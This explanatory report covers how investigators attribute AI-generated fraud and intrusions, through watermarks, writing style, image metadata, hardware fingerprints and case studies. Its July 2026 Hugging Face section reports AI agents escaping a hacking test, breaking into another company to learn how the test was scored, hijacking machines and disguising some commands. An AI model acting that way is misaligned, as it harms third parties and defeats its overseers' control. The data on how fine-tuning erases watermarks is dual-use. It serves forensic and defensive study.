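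An investigator without the key can't run the test on an email, but they could query the suspected model to see whether it has a watermark. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) examines one method. The tester prompts the model with many combinations of a phrase, such as "I ate", and a repeated digit, and makes it choose one of four words each time. If the model has a watermark, some digits should make a word less likely whatever the phrase. But a model may have other biases that follow the same pattern, and this method can't distinguish them from a watermark.

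### Why self-hosted models usually escape

A language model produces a score for every possible next token, and separate sampling software then picks one. The green-list method adds its watermark at this sampling stage. Whoever hosts the model controls the sampling software, so a user who self-hosts can choose software that adds no watermark, even if the law requires the developer to mark the model's output.

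Researchers have therefore tried to build the watermark into the model's weights, so that ordinary sampling produces watermarked text. One approach, distillation, trains a model to imitate another model's watermarked output. Another, GaussMark, makes small random changes to some of the weights and later checks whether a text fits those changes.

People often modify open-weight models, so a watermark also has to survive those changes. In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) put several watermarks into Llama-2-7B, modified the model in common ways and generated 100 texts of 200 tokens after each change. The table shows the share of watermarked texts they detected, at a threshold where 5% of unmarked texts would also test positive.

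| Change to the marked model | Distilled green-list mark | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| Quantization to 4 bits | 98–99% | 95–97% |
| Removing half the weights | 98–100% | 91–97% |
| Equal merge with the unmarked original | 50% | 68% |
| 500 steps of training on web text | 35% | 48% |
| 2,500 steps of training on web text | 22% | 29% |
| 2,500 steps of training on maths problems | 55% | 66% |

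The watermark would probably survive if a fraudster downloaded the model and only shrank it to fit a home computer. It would often fail if somebody had retrained the model first, even for an innocent reason. Gloaguen and colleagues cite nearly 200,000 models on Hugging Face as evidence that people often share edited versions.

### Stronger marks

Newer marks last longer. In *OpenStamp*, Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026) added a mark by changing only the model's last layer, which turns its internal numbers into token scores. At a 1% false-positive rate, they still detected 91% of texts from Llama-2-7B and 79% from Mistral-7B after another model had paraphrased them. After they trained the marked Llama model to follow instructions, they detected all of its news-style text but only 70% of its answers to instructions. The 70% figure is the relevant one for fraud, because a request for an email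 in a bank's style is an instruction.

OpenStamp has two drawbacks for investigators. Its score, unlike z in the green-list test, does not correspond to a fixed probability, so an expert witness could not calculate from it how often unwatermarked text would score as high. The developer must also keep the original last layer secret, because anyone who had both it and the watermarked layer could subtract one from the other and find the watermark. Bakshi and colleagues therefore say the method can't be used on models whose original weights are already public. This rules out the Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 models that were most common on exposed Ollama servers.

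Many large models consist partly of "experts", groups of weights that the model uses only for some tokens. In *WoE Wrote It?*, te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026) trained a few secretly chosen experts to favour green tokens. To test a text, they run it through their own copy of the model, find where those experts would have been active and check the tokens that follow for a bias towards green ones. Across eight models, they detected an average of 92.5% of marked texts at a 1% false-positive rate. After 1,000 steps of further training, they still detected 60–66%. They designed the mark to trace stolen weights, but a company could presumably put it in weights it publishes, as long as it never releases the unmarked version.

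Merging is a separate problem because it takes little compute and is popular. Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, simulated merges while training the watermark, which raised detection after one kind of merge by an average of 25 percentage points. Retraining still reduced detection from about 98% to 15–25% on the subject of the new training and 28–40% on other subjects.

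*SAME* (2026) describes a mark that lasted through repeated retraining on different tasks. Checking for it requires private responses from the model, so the mark would be more useful for identifying a model on a seized server than for tracing an email.

A mark in a text is good evidence that the marked model, or one derived from it, wrote the text. The lack of a mark is almost no evidence about the text's source, since most open-weight models never had one.

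### Identifying the model from its style

Text from a model also tends to have distinctive wording, even without a watermark. Ko and colleagues built a tool called ATLAS to recognise it. For each family of models, such as GPT or Claude, they adapted a small language model to predict that family's writing. ATLAS calculates how likely each adapted model would be to write a given text and picks the best match. It also limits the influence of any one token, so a single unusual word can't decide the result.

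Researchers tested ATLAS on texts of roughly 90 to 220 words from five model families: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama. They trained it on the oldest of four versions in each family and kept the other three for testing. Random guessing among the five families would be right 20% of the time.

| Test texts | ATLAS | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Same subjects and model versions as in training | 99.7% | 99.6% |
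| New subjects | 98.0% | 95.3% |
| New model versions | 84.3% | 72.0% |
| New subjects and new versions | 74.3% | 65.3% |

The last row most closely resembles a real investigation, because a fraudster may use a model released after the tool was. In this test, ATLAS named the wrong model family about one time in four.

In all these tests, the right answer was one of the five families. Real investigations have far more candidates. *MultiGhostBench* (2026) compares seven collections of test texts that cover 5 to 20 models each, and an investigator can't assume that the fraudster's model is one of these models.

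ATLAS can attribute text to the wrong model when the true source was not in its training data. In another experiment, Ko and colleagues trained it only on GPT, Claude and Gemini, then gave it text from other companies' models. It matched 94% of the texts from MiniMax-M2.7 Turbo and 85% of those from Kimi-K2.6 to Claude, and 91% of those from DeepSeek-V4-Pro to GPT. It also matched four newer open-weight models mostly to GPT.

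ATLAS can reject a text that fits none of the families. It rejected 68% of the texts from Falcon3-7B and 75% from Granite-3.0-8B, but at most 0.4% from the seven recent models in the main comparison, including MiniMax, Kimi and DeepSeek. Texts from these recent models may fit one of the families because developers trained some of the models on output from Claude or GPT. ATLAS identified the source in all six cases where the researchers knew of such training, but they don't claim that it happened with the seven recent models.

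Attributing text to the wrong model could waste an investigator's time. If a fraudster writes an email with DeepSeek on a home computer and ATLAS attributes it to GPT, police may ask OpenAI for records of an account that doesn't exist.

### Settings saved in image files

Image programs often save much better evidence than text programs. ComfyUI writes the prompt and the workflow, which is the full set of steps that produced the image, into its output files by default. The workflow usually includes the model's filename and the seed, a number that determines the random starting point.

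Several interfaces for Stable Diffusion, a family of open-weight image models, also save their settings. SD Prompt Reader can extract these settings from the output of the A1111 web UI, Easy Diffusion, InvokeAI and others. *An Edge-First Multimodal Asset Management Studio and Retrieval Engine* (2026) cautions that a ComfyUI workflow can be ambiguous because it may contain disconnected steps or custom components that a reader doesn't understand. An examiner should check that a prompt in the file was used to generate the image.

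Suppose a fraudster makes a fake photograph of a bank employee's badge and emails it to a victim. If the file still contains its workflow, and police find the same model on a suspect's computer, an examiner can run the workflow again. With the same model, seed, settings and software, the new image should be nearly identical. A match would be very strong evidence of how the image was made, but weaker evidence that the suspect's computer made it, because anyone who received the file also received the workflow.

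ComfyUI's *Workflow metadata* warns that the saved data is not a digital signature and doesn't prove who created a file. Users can turn this metadata off, and other programs may remove it when they resave the image. According to IPTC, a standards body for the news media, uploading to Facebook and other social platforms is one of the main ways images lose their metadata. Investigators should therefore ask the victim for the original file, not a screenshot or a copy from a social media post.

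Companies that host image models often add a different kind of metadata so that platforms can tell that AI made the image, but platforms don't always label these images. For Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, a journalist made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, labelling 67%, while Instagram labelled 15 of 105.

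Companies use different standards for AI metadata. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* reports that Instagram recognised some images from Meta AI but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, because they weren't checking the field that Meta uses. A missing label is therefore poor evidence that a photograph is real, especially as a self-hosted model may never have added the metadata.

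### Fingerprints in the pixels

An image without metadata may still contain faint patterns from the model that made it. *ImageAttributionBench* (Mou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested methods of recognising these patterns in images from 31 models, 17 of them open. The best method identified the right model for 97.5% of undamaged images, compared with about 3% for random guessing.

Many platforms compress uploaded images, and compression greatly reduced the accuracy of most methods. Moderate JPEG compression lowered HiFi-Net's accuracy from 96.8% to 16.0%, but Omni-DFA's only from 97.2% to 96.1%. Omni-DFA was still 83.8% accurate after heavy compression. An investigator working from a social media copy therefore needs to know how the chosen method performs on compressed images.

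Accuracy also depends on the subject of the picture. When Mou and colleagues trained the methods on one subject, such as cats or bedrooms, and tested them on others, the best average accuracy was 71.3%, even without compression. Some methods had evidently learned features of the subject as well as features of the model that generated the picture.

Most methods also recognise only the models they were trained on, and *Few-Shot Synthetic Image Attribution* (2025) notes that they typically need retraining for a new one. *Face-trace* (2026) proposes a way to flag faces from unknown models and group those that probably share a source. These groups could help police connect fake profile photographs from several frauds, though they wouldn't identify the model.

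### Code style

*The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (2025) argues that each model also leaves distinctive patterns in the structure of the code it writes. It reviews earlier work in which researchers identified, with more than 95% accuracy, which of five models had written a piece of code.

Those researchers knew that one of the five had written it. *AICD Bench* (2026) calls it increasingly impractical to identify individual models as their number grows, and tries to identify the model's family instead. *GoCoMA* (2026) states that existing methods fail when they must handle several programming languages.

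Malicious code is likely to be even harder to trace. A script may combine a model's output, code copied from a public website and the criminal's own changes, and an automatic formatter can change the layout of the whole file. Even if an examiner correctly identifies the model family, millions of ordinary programmers may use it. Code style can help examiners decide which suspect's computer to examine first, but it is weak evidence against any suspect.

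### The machine and the person

A generated email doesn't contain the serial number of the computer that produced it, but different kinds of hardware and software round numbers slightly differently, which occasionally changes a model's answer. In *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026) asked the same model on different systems whether England had lost a game in the 1966 World Cup. The probability of "yes" was 38% on one system and 56% on another.

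They then ran thousands of prompts on 30 combinations of hardware and software and trained a classifier on the answers. When the model always chose its most likely token, the classifier identified the inference engine and the type of graphics processor every time, and for some models just over 100 prompts were enough. With random sampling, which is common in chat programs, average accuracy was 76% to 80% for the engine and 58% to 78% for the processor. Zhang, Foerster and colleagues had earlier distinguished processor types with 84% to 100% accuracy in *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (2024), but they had access to the model's internal workings.

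Investigators could use this method only while the model was still responding to queries, and they would need to know the model and its system prompt. The method would identify a type of processor, such as an Nvidia A100, but not a particular machine. It could help rule out a seized computer with a different type of processor.

Generated output is even harder to trace to a user than to a model. A company hosting a model could give each account its own watermark key, so that a marked email could be traced to the account that generated it. But developers of open-weight models generally release the same version to everyone, so the watermark would be the same for every user.

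The prompt stored in an image file is probably the best clue to the person, because the user may have typed it. Suppose the prompt for the fake badge misspells the bank's name. If a saved chat on a suspect's computer contains the same misspelling and the text of the fraudulent email, the two files support each other. The suspect could still have copied the prompt from somebody else's image.

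## What can the victim of an attack learn about the model behind it?

After a break-in, a company usually has more to examine than a single email or image. It may have the attacker's commands, their exact times, the network addresses they came from, the malware and the altered files. If an AI agent carried out the attack, the victim has only part of what the agent's transcript would contain. It can see the commands because they ran on its machines, but the instructions, the model's reasoning and usually the model's name stay with whoever ran the agent.

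### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, an intruder got into the internal systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an agent framework that had carried out many thousands of actions from many short-lived sandboxes. The framework appeared to be based on software for security research. Hugging Face did not know which model the framework used, or even whether it was a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model.

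Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models were responsible. It had been testing them on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well agents can exploit software flaws. The models had reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on the test.

Hugging Face had unusually good evidence. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's later timeline of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face reconstructed these actions from logs on an outside machine that the agents had hijacked and worked from. It retrieved some of those logs while stopping the attack, then matched them with its own logs.

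Most victims would not have the outside logs. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), 4,914 of the actions happened on 9 and 10 July, before the agents reached Hugging Face's production servers. The company's own logs probably showed few of these, so without the logs from the hijacked machine it might have missed more than a quarter of the record.

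Some of the evidence was also encoded. A simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen passwords, keys and tokens that Hugging Face recovered after working out the encoding. The company first tried to analyse the logs with hosted models, but their safeguards blocked the requests for containing real attack commands, so it switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own hardware.

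The logs also contained misleading material. SANS, a security training organisation, describes agent monologues mixed in with the logged events, and test code that responders could not tell apart from rootkits (malware that hides deep in a system). Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. Investigators should therefore check an agent's remarks about its progress against what changed on the server.

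### How the two companies made the connection

At first, neither company realised they were dealing with the same incident. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents' activity on its own network. On 20 July, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in somebody else's online account, and contacted Hugging Face again.

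Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials because its attacker had taken them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this reply as the moment OpenAI realised it was responsible. Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the hostname of an OpenAI server.

That hostname pointed directly to the organisation behind the attack. The published accounts do not make clear when Hugging Face found it, or whether anyone there had recognised it as OpenAI's. One hostname is easy to overlook among 17,000 events, and an attacker could plant a false one. The matching credentials and storage account made the connection much more convincing. But the companies could compare these only because OpenAI got in touch, which a criminal with a self-hosted model would have no reason to do.

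### What only OpenAI's records could settle

| Question | Hugging Face's evidence | OpenAI's records |
|---|---|---|
| Was it an agent? | Yes, apparently built on security research software | Yes, roughly 700 agents taking a hacking test |
| Which model? | Unknown | Mainly an unreleased research model, with some activity by GPT-5.6 Sol |
| What was it after? | Apparently the answers to the test | Mainly information about how the test was scored |
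| Who ran it? | Unknown, apart from the hostname | OpenAI |

The number of agents was hard to judge from outside. *Dead Drops in Public* (2026), by the security company HiddenLayer, examined 510 files that one or more agents had left in two public Hugging Face repositories over about eight and a half hours. The same login procedure had been written at least three times, and filenames had been guessed one by one when a directory listing would have given them. HiddenLayer suggested that limited memory, repeated sandbox resets, or several copies of a model working in parallel could explain this, but it could not tell which from the files.

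For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) had access to about 1,300 of OpenAI's transcripts, including the models' reasoning. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Much of the duplication therefore probably came from agents working in parallel.

The transcripts also changed the explanation of the motive. Hugging Face concluded in its timeline that the agent wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI had initially said much the same. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scoring program. According to Tom's Hardware, Hugging Face's chief science officer had noticed the intruder browsing cybersecurity datasets instead of looking for anything a criminal could sell. This was good evidence that the motive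 wasn't money, but it was consistent with both of the other explanations.

Hugging Face would also have struggled to tell the two models apart by their behaviour. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent repeated a technique that the research model had used, and agents running on the two models shared information on the same message board. Two models that use the same commands and stolen credentials can look identical in a victim's logs.

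OpenAI's records were also imperfect. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents had disguised some of their commands, though only on a small scale. Investigators should therefore compare an operator's transcripts with the victim's logs, even when the operator cooperates fully.

### Signs of an automated attacker

Hugging Face eventually got an answer about the model, but investigators of another intrusion two months earlier had only evidence from the victim's side. *AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) describes this attack, which Sysdig recorded on 10 May. The attacker used a known flaw to enter a marimo notebook, a web-based programming tool, and took two cloud credentials from it. They used these to fetch a login key from the victim's Amazon cloud account, then used the key to enter a gateway server and copied an internal database from there. Clark counts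 four pivots, or moves from one system to another.

The attack lasted almost 69 minutes by Clark's timeline, although the summary puts it at under an hour. The timeline shows no activity for the 48 minutes between the end of the notebook session and the first cloud request. Clark thinks the attacker was moving the credentials from one set of tools to another, which a person could have done by hand. Most of the evidence for an agent comes from the last 113 seconds, when the attacker opened eight sessions on the gateway server.

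Several commands depended on the results of earlier ones. The attacker read a password from a file and used it to open the database. They also received a list of login keys and chose one about 20 seconds later. Something was evidently reading the results during the attack, but Clark accepts that a complex enough script could do this too.

The format of the commands also suited a language model. They put separators between results, cut long output to 30 or 40 lines and often discarded error messages, which saves space in a model's context window. Each of these features also appears in scripts that people write, so Clark relies on the combination.

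Clark's argument about the database is weaker. The attacker copied a table called `credential`, and Clark thinks a model guessed the name, because nothing on the gateway server showed which application used the database. But the attacker had requested a list of the database's tables eight seconds earlier. If that request worked, the name could have come from the list.

One block of commands began with a comment in Chinese meaning "See what else we can do." The comment looks like a model's planning note and would be odd in a finished script. It is weak evidence of who was responsible, because the operator might speak Chinese, the model might have switched languages, or someone might have added the comment to mislead investigators.

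Speed alone is poor evidence of AI. Eight sessions in 113 seconds is about one every 14 seconds, which a person pasting prepared commands could manage. The sessions came from six addresses belonging to Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs customers' code on Cloudflare's network. Clark acknowledges that changing addresses like this requires automation but not AI.

Together, the signs make an agent the most likely explanation for the final stage. Clark goes further and calls AI the "clear-cut answer", but does not test the signs on attacks by people or ordinary scripts, so their false-alarm rate is unknown. The duplicated work at Hugging Face may be a better sign, because a person who has already written a login procedure will normally reuse it. But a team of people who don't talk to each other might also duplicate work.

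None of the signs identified the model. Clark names neither a model nor an operator, and the addresses lead only to a network in Indonesia and to Cloudflare. Cloudflare might have an account record for whoever set up the relay. The victim's logs would look the same whether that person ran the model at home, on a rented machine or through a commercial service.

### Malware that carries its prompts

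Victims can learn much more when the attacker puts the prompts inside the malware. In August 2025, the security company ESET reported PromptLock, which it described as the first known AI-powered ransomware. Ransomware locks or steals a victim's files and demands payment. According to Infosecurity Magazine, ESET found Windows and Linux versions on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for scanning, but no sign of real attacks.

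PromptLock contained fixed prompts and sent them through Ollama's API to gpt-oss:20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model wrote short scripts, which the malware ran to search and copy the victim's files. iTnews' *ESET spots "PromptLock" AI-powered ransomware* explains that PromptLock connected to a copy of the model running elsewhere instead of downloading the model, which takes up several gigabytes.

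An examiner with the malware could read the prompts and the model's name in it without finding the machine that ran the model. The name shows only which model the program requested. The prompts are probably more useful for connecting attacks, because they are fixed and would be the same in every copy of that version of the malware. The model may write a different script each time, so the scripts' hashes would not match.

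ESET correctly suspected that PromptLock was experimental or unfinished. Security Boulevard's *NYU Scientists Develop, ESET Detects First AI-Powered Ransomware* (2025) reports that researchers at New York University had built it for a paper on what they called Ransomware 3.0. The prompts showed what the program was meant to do, but someone reading them could easily have mistaken an academic experiment for a criminal's unfinished work.

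LameHug, by contrast, appeared in real attacks. On 10 July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, received reports of suspicious emails that impersonated ministry officials, according to The Hacker News (2025). The emails came from compromised accounts and carried the malware in a ZIP file. LameHug sent fixed task descriptions to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It then ran the Windows commands that the model returned, which collected documents and details of the computer.

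Although Qwen2.5-Coder is an open-weight model, LameHug reached it through Hugging Face's API, so the victim's network logs could show connections to Hugging Face. Splunk's *Analytics Story* describes such connections as abnormal in most businesses. Investigators could also have asked Hugging Face for any records it had of the requests and the account behind them. PromptLock's design leaves no comparable source of records unless investigators can find the Ollama server.

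CERT-UA linked LameHug with moderate confidence to APT28, a Russian state hacking group. Mishcon de Reya's *Russian "LameHug" malware uses GenAI to automate attacks* (2025) notes that CERT-UA did not explain why. The choice of model would be weak evidence of that link, because anyone could use Qwen2.5-Coder through the same service.

Attackers do not have to put prompts in their malware. In both of the 2026 intrusions, the model's instructions stayed outside the victim's systems. The tool that Sysdig captured in June exposed its prompts to the server running the model, not to a victim.

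### How far the evidence reaches

The four cases reached different levels of attribution. The table covers what the victim's evidence or the malware could show without the operator's help.

| Case | Tool | Model | Machine | Person or group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptLock | The malware itself | Named in the malware | A server elsewhere | Unknown |
| LameHug | The malware itself | Named in the malware | Reached through Hugging Face | APT28, with moderate confidence |
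| Sysdig, May 2026 | Probably an agent, framework unknown | Unknown | Relay addresses only | Unknown |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | An agent framework of a recognisable type | Unknown | A hijacked machine and an OpenAI hostname | Unknown |

Victims can often identify the kind of tool used in an attack, but they usually need the attacker's prompts or settings to identify the model. They may be able to identify the machine first. Hugging Face had the hostname of an OpenAI server when it still didn't know which model was behind the attack.

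A victim cannot reliably tell who wrote an attacker's code from its quality. On a single day, the agents in the Hugging Face attack produced both well-made encryption and a crude eight-line program for stealing credentials. HiddenLayer warns against judging an attacker's ability from a sample of such tools.

The most useful details for a victim to preserve are those that could also appear in the attacker's files, such as the exact credentials stolen, the names of storage accounts, and the full text and time of each command. If police later seize a laptop with an agent framework on it, they can search its transcripts for the same details. A stolen password in a tool result, recorded at the moment the victim's server sent it, would connect the laptop to the attack. The session's settings might then show which model the agent was using.

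## Which mistakes have exposed offenders, before AI and since?

Police must identify a suspect before they can search that person's laptop. In many computer crimes, offenders revealed their own names by mistake, which investigators call an operational security (opsec) failure. Such mistakes long predate AI, and the older cases are useful for comparison because court papers often describe both how investigators found a name and how they proved the case.

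### Four cases from before AI

Ross Ulbricht created Silk Road, an online market, mainly for illegal drugs, that ran from 2011 to 2013. Users reached it through Tor, a network that passes traffic through several computers to hide where it came from, and paid in Bitcoin. Ulbricht managed the site under the name Dread Pirate Roberts.

The FBI found Ross Ulbricht, who ran the online black market Silk Road, through a reused username. In early 2011, someone called "altoid" advertised Silk Road on internet forums. Months later, altoid tried to hire an IT specialist on a Bitcoin forum and told applicants to write to a Gmail address made up of Ulbricht's first and last names. Techdirt's *FBI's Case Against Silk Road Boss Is A Fascinating Read* describes how the criminal complaint connected these posts. The Register (2013) reports a similar mistake on Stack Overflow, a programming help site. Ulbricht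 asked there, under his own name, how to connect to a hidden Tor service, then changed the account name to "frosty". The FBI obtained the original name with a subpoena.

These traces made Ulbricht a suspect, but they didn't prove that he was still running the site in 2013. In *United States of America v. Ulbricht*, appeals judge Lynch (2017) recounts that a separate team in Maryland had investigated two other men but later stopped suspecting them. In September 2013, investigators obtained orders to record which internet addresses Ulbricht's home router exchanged traffic with, but not the content of that traffic. They used these records to compare when he was online with when Roberts was.

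The best evidence was on Ulbricht's laptop, which was encrypted. According to Lawfare's *Cybercrime Roundup*, an FBI computer scientist testified that the laptop would have become "a brick" if Ulbricht had closed it. On 1 October 2013, agents watched Ulbricht enter a public library in San Francisco, and a few minutes later Roberts appeared in Silk Road's staff chat. An undercover agent who had taken over a staff member's account asked Roberts to check some flagged messages on the site. Once Roberts had logged in to do so, agents arrested Ulbricht and seized the laptop, which had the same chat open on its screen.

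The laptop held a journal about running Silk Road, thousands of pages of chat logs with its staff, and spreadsheets of its servers and profits. It also held the private key that Roberts used to sign his posts. The matching public key stayed the same for as long as the site existed, which linked the laptop to Roberts's signed posts from every period. This link mattered because Roberts takes his name from a story in which one person after another uses it, so Silk Road could in principle have changed hands. About 89% of the Bitcoin on the laptop had come from Silk Road's servers. A jury convicted Ulbricht in 2015, and the appeals court upheld the verdict in 2017. He received a presidential pardon in January 2025, according to Kris Yotam's wiki.

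Alexandre Cazes ran AlphaBay, a later market that the FBI considered about ten times the size of Silk Road. When the site launched in 2014, its welcome emails had his personal Hotmail address in the header. The address also appeared in password-reset emails, according to *United States of America v. Alexandre Cazes*, a case summary from UNODC, the United Nations crime office. Investigators traced it to a LinkedIn profile, PayPal accounts and forum posts. Vice's *Alleged Dark Web Kingpin Doxed Himself With His Personal Hotmail Address* reports that police learned of the header only in December 2016, two years after the emails went out. By then Cazes could not remove the address, because the emails were in other people's inboxes.

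Undercover purchases showed what people were selling on AlphaBay, and Cazes's laptop linked him to running the site. In July 2017, authorities deliberately took AlphaBay offline, and Thai police raided his home in Bangkok. They found the laptop open, unencrypted and logged in to AlphaBay's server as "Admin", because he had been trying to restart the site. It contained passwords, encryption keys and a spreadsheet of his assets that matched what investigators had already calculated from other documents. Cazes died in custody a week later, so no trial tested this evidence.

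Hector Monsegur, known online as Sabu, was a leader of the hacking group LulzSec in 2011. According to press reports after his arrest, he normally hid his network address but once logged in to a chat server without hiding it. Investigators can sometimes match such an address to a name through the internet provider's customer records. Monsegur agreed to cooperate when FBI agents came to his home in June 2011, and he pleaded guilty that August, so the prosecution didn't have to prove its case at trial.

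Eldo Kim, a Harvard student, made the subtler mistake of using Tor on a network that recorded its use. On the morning of 16 December 2013, several Harvard offices received identical bomb threats by email, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts. Court papers quoted by Connecticut Public (2013) say that the sender used a disposable email service through Tor. Harvard's network records showed that Kim had used Tor on the campus Wi-Fi in the hours before the emails arrived.

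Tor had worked as designed, since nothing in the emails led back to Kim. But it didn't hide that he was using Tor, and probably few other people on the network were doing so that morning. If there were ten, investigators had ten people to interview instead of thousands. The records could not show which of them wrote the emails, but Kim admitted to the FBI and campus police the same evening that he had.

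### VoidLink: a team that existed on paper

The recent AI cases begin with a different mistake, in which the offender leaves working files where anyone can read them. Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (20 January 2026) describes malware designed to work inside cloud systems and hide deep in the operating system. The researchers at first thought a large, experienced team had built it.

The developer had left an open directory on a server, a folder whose contents anyone on the web could list and download. It held source code, test results and a large set of planning documents in Chinese. The earliest document, dated 27 November 2025, assigned 20 weeks of work to three teams, each using a different programming language. Together, the plans covered more than 30 weeks. But a test report from 4 December, a week after the first plan, recorded a working program of more than 88,000 lines, or over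 12,000 lines a day.

Other files in the directory explained the speed. The developer had used TRAE, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant. TRAE automatically saves helper files containing parts of the user's instructions, and someone had apparently copied these to the server along with the source code. They showed that the developer first gave the assistant some notes and a small existing program, and asked for a design and a work plan. The three teams and their schedules came from that plan, and the assistant then probably followed it to write the code.

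The researchers tested this by giving the recovered plans to the same editor and asking it to build the program stage by stage. The new code resembled VoidLink in structure and content. This confirms that the method works but is weaker evidence of who wrote the original, because a human programmer following such detailed instructions would also have produced similar code. The speed of VoidLink's development is more convincing evidence of AI authorship.

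The one-week figure depends on dates from the developer's own files, and those dates could be wrong. Some independent evidence supports them. Someone had submitted a compiled copy of VoidLink to VirusTotal by about the time of the test report, so a working version existed by then. Check Point's researchers also watched the malware gain features much faster than the plans allowed for. But only the developer's files support the late November start date, and if the work began in the summer, the one-week figure would be wrong.

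Check Point concludes that VoidLink was "likely" the work of one person. The files remove the main reason to believe three teams built it, but they can't rule out two people sharing a computer, and they don't name anyone. The assistant, TRAE SOLO, was available only as a paid product, so the company behind it might have a payment record that could identify the buyer. Check Point doesn't mention anyone asking for that record.

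### The FortiGate campaign: plans, prompts and passwords

FortiGate devices are firewalls that many organisations also use to let staff connect remotely. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, an attacker got into more than 600 of them in over 55 countries. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) explains that the devices had login pages open to the internet, weak passwords and no second check such as a code sent to a phone, so the attacker did not need an unknown software flaw.

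Amazon's researchers found a publicly accessible server that held the attacker's tools. The attacker had stored other files there unencrypted, including attack plans written by AI, victims' firewall settings and source code. The files also included notes on failures and successes. Many attacks failed because the target had installed security updates or closed the necessary ports, and the notes on one victim described its most important systems as well protected.

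These notes let AWS judge the attacker's ability more reliably than a victim could. A victim sees only the attack on its own network, which may have gone unusually well or badly. AWS could see that the attacker ran standard tools competently but could not fix them when they failed, and usually moved on to an easier target.

The attacker used at least two commercial AI services. Once, the attacker gave a model the full layout of a victim's internal network, including working passwords, and asked how to get further in. The company behind that model would have received the request, so it might have been able to identify the account and warn the victim. AWS doesn't name the companies or report what they knew.

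CyberInsider's *Hacker used AI to breach 600 FortiGate appliances across 55 countries* describes a separate investigation that found records of the AI sessions. An independent researcher analyzed an exposed server with more than 1,400 files, apparently from the same campaign. Two folders, named `claude` and `claude-0`, contained saved prompts and the results of tasks. A settings file contained login details for a network and a list of hacking tools that the agent could run without asking. The attacker had also written a program that sent information about victims' networks to DeepSeek and Claude, which returned plans and lists of priorities.

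The settings file is particularly useful evidence of intent. If a suspect approved a hacking tool there in advance, with the password for a particular network already filled in, it is much harder to argue that the agent chose the tool by itself during a long session.

AWS counted more than 600 compromised devices in over 55 countries, while the logs on the exposed server covered 2,516 targets in 106 countries. Both figures can be right, because the logs included targets that the attacker's software processed but the attacker didn't get into. The figures would also differ if the server belonged to someone else, which CyberInsider's cautious wording leaves open.

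AWS describes the attacker as a Russian-speaking individual or small group, probably motivated by money. It inferred the language from the notes and the motive from the choice of victims. AWS also published two network addresses but did not name the attacker.

Several other operators made a similar mistake in 2026. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes a server with files from Claude Code and OpenClaw, and a collection of passwords and keys stolen from many victims. CloudSEK found that a Chinese-speaking operator had put an entire home folder on the public internet, with records from four coding agents. CybersecAsia's *Autonomous AI agent scans 460 targets, exposes hacking infrastructure after error* (2026) describes an August case in which a sensitive file leaked by accident from a campaign that had broken into three organisations. Like the operator CloudSEK found, the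 one in this case spoke Chinese and controlled the Hermes agent framework through Telegram. Nobody has shown that they were the same person, but it would be unwise to count every report as a separate offender.

### The prompt logs that Cisco Talos collected

Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, from August 2026, covers many operators. Talos, Cisco's security research group, collected prompt logs that programs such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini leave on the computers where people use them. It used these, along with the agents' standing instructions, saved memories and output, to work out each operator's aims, language and skill.

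Talos calls the collection significant but doesn't say how many logs or operators it includes, or how it obtained them. A Beers with Talos podcast episode about the research mentions accidental leaks of attackers' infrastructure, so exposed servers were probably one source. The table summarises the main cases.

| Operator | Records that survived | What they showed |
|---|---|---|
| Botnet operator | A conversation | Building tools to flood targets with traffic, apparently from nearly 2,000 hijacked Android TVs |
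| Bulk emailer | Five sessions and the project's files | A system for testing tens of millions of email addresses |
| French-speaking credential thief | Standing instructions, settings and output | A list of 9,180 target hosts and stolen data from 54 |
| Turkish-speaking miner | Conversations, scripts and logs | Up to 582 machines mining cryptocurrency |
| Russian-speaking fraudster | An agent's saved memories | A chatbot for cheating people out of cryptocurrency |
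| Spanish-speaking attacker | An OpenClaw agent's files and conversations | A database with over 1,300 users, copied from an app inside Telegram |
| Hephaestus group | Instructions for more than a dozen agents | Break-ins, mainly in Southeast Asia |
| Portuguese-speaking security tester | 64 sessions | About 1.9 million passwords tried, none successfully |
| Chinese-speaking operator | Two very long sessions | Over 4,200 tool actions, some of which found recordings from live cameras |

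Long conversations were useful because people's stated reasons changed over the course of them. The botnet operator first claimed to be testing a home network's protection, but later complained that bots were failing to connect and mentioned the Android TVs. The model then started to object, but it had already written the basic tool. An investigator with only the first few messages might have believed the story about the home network.

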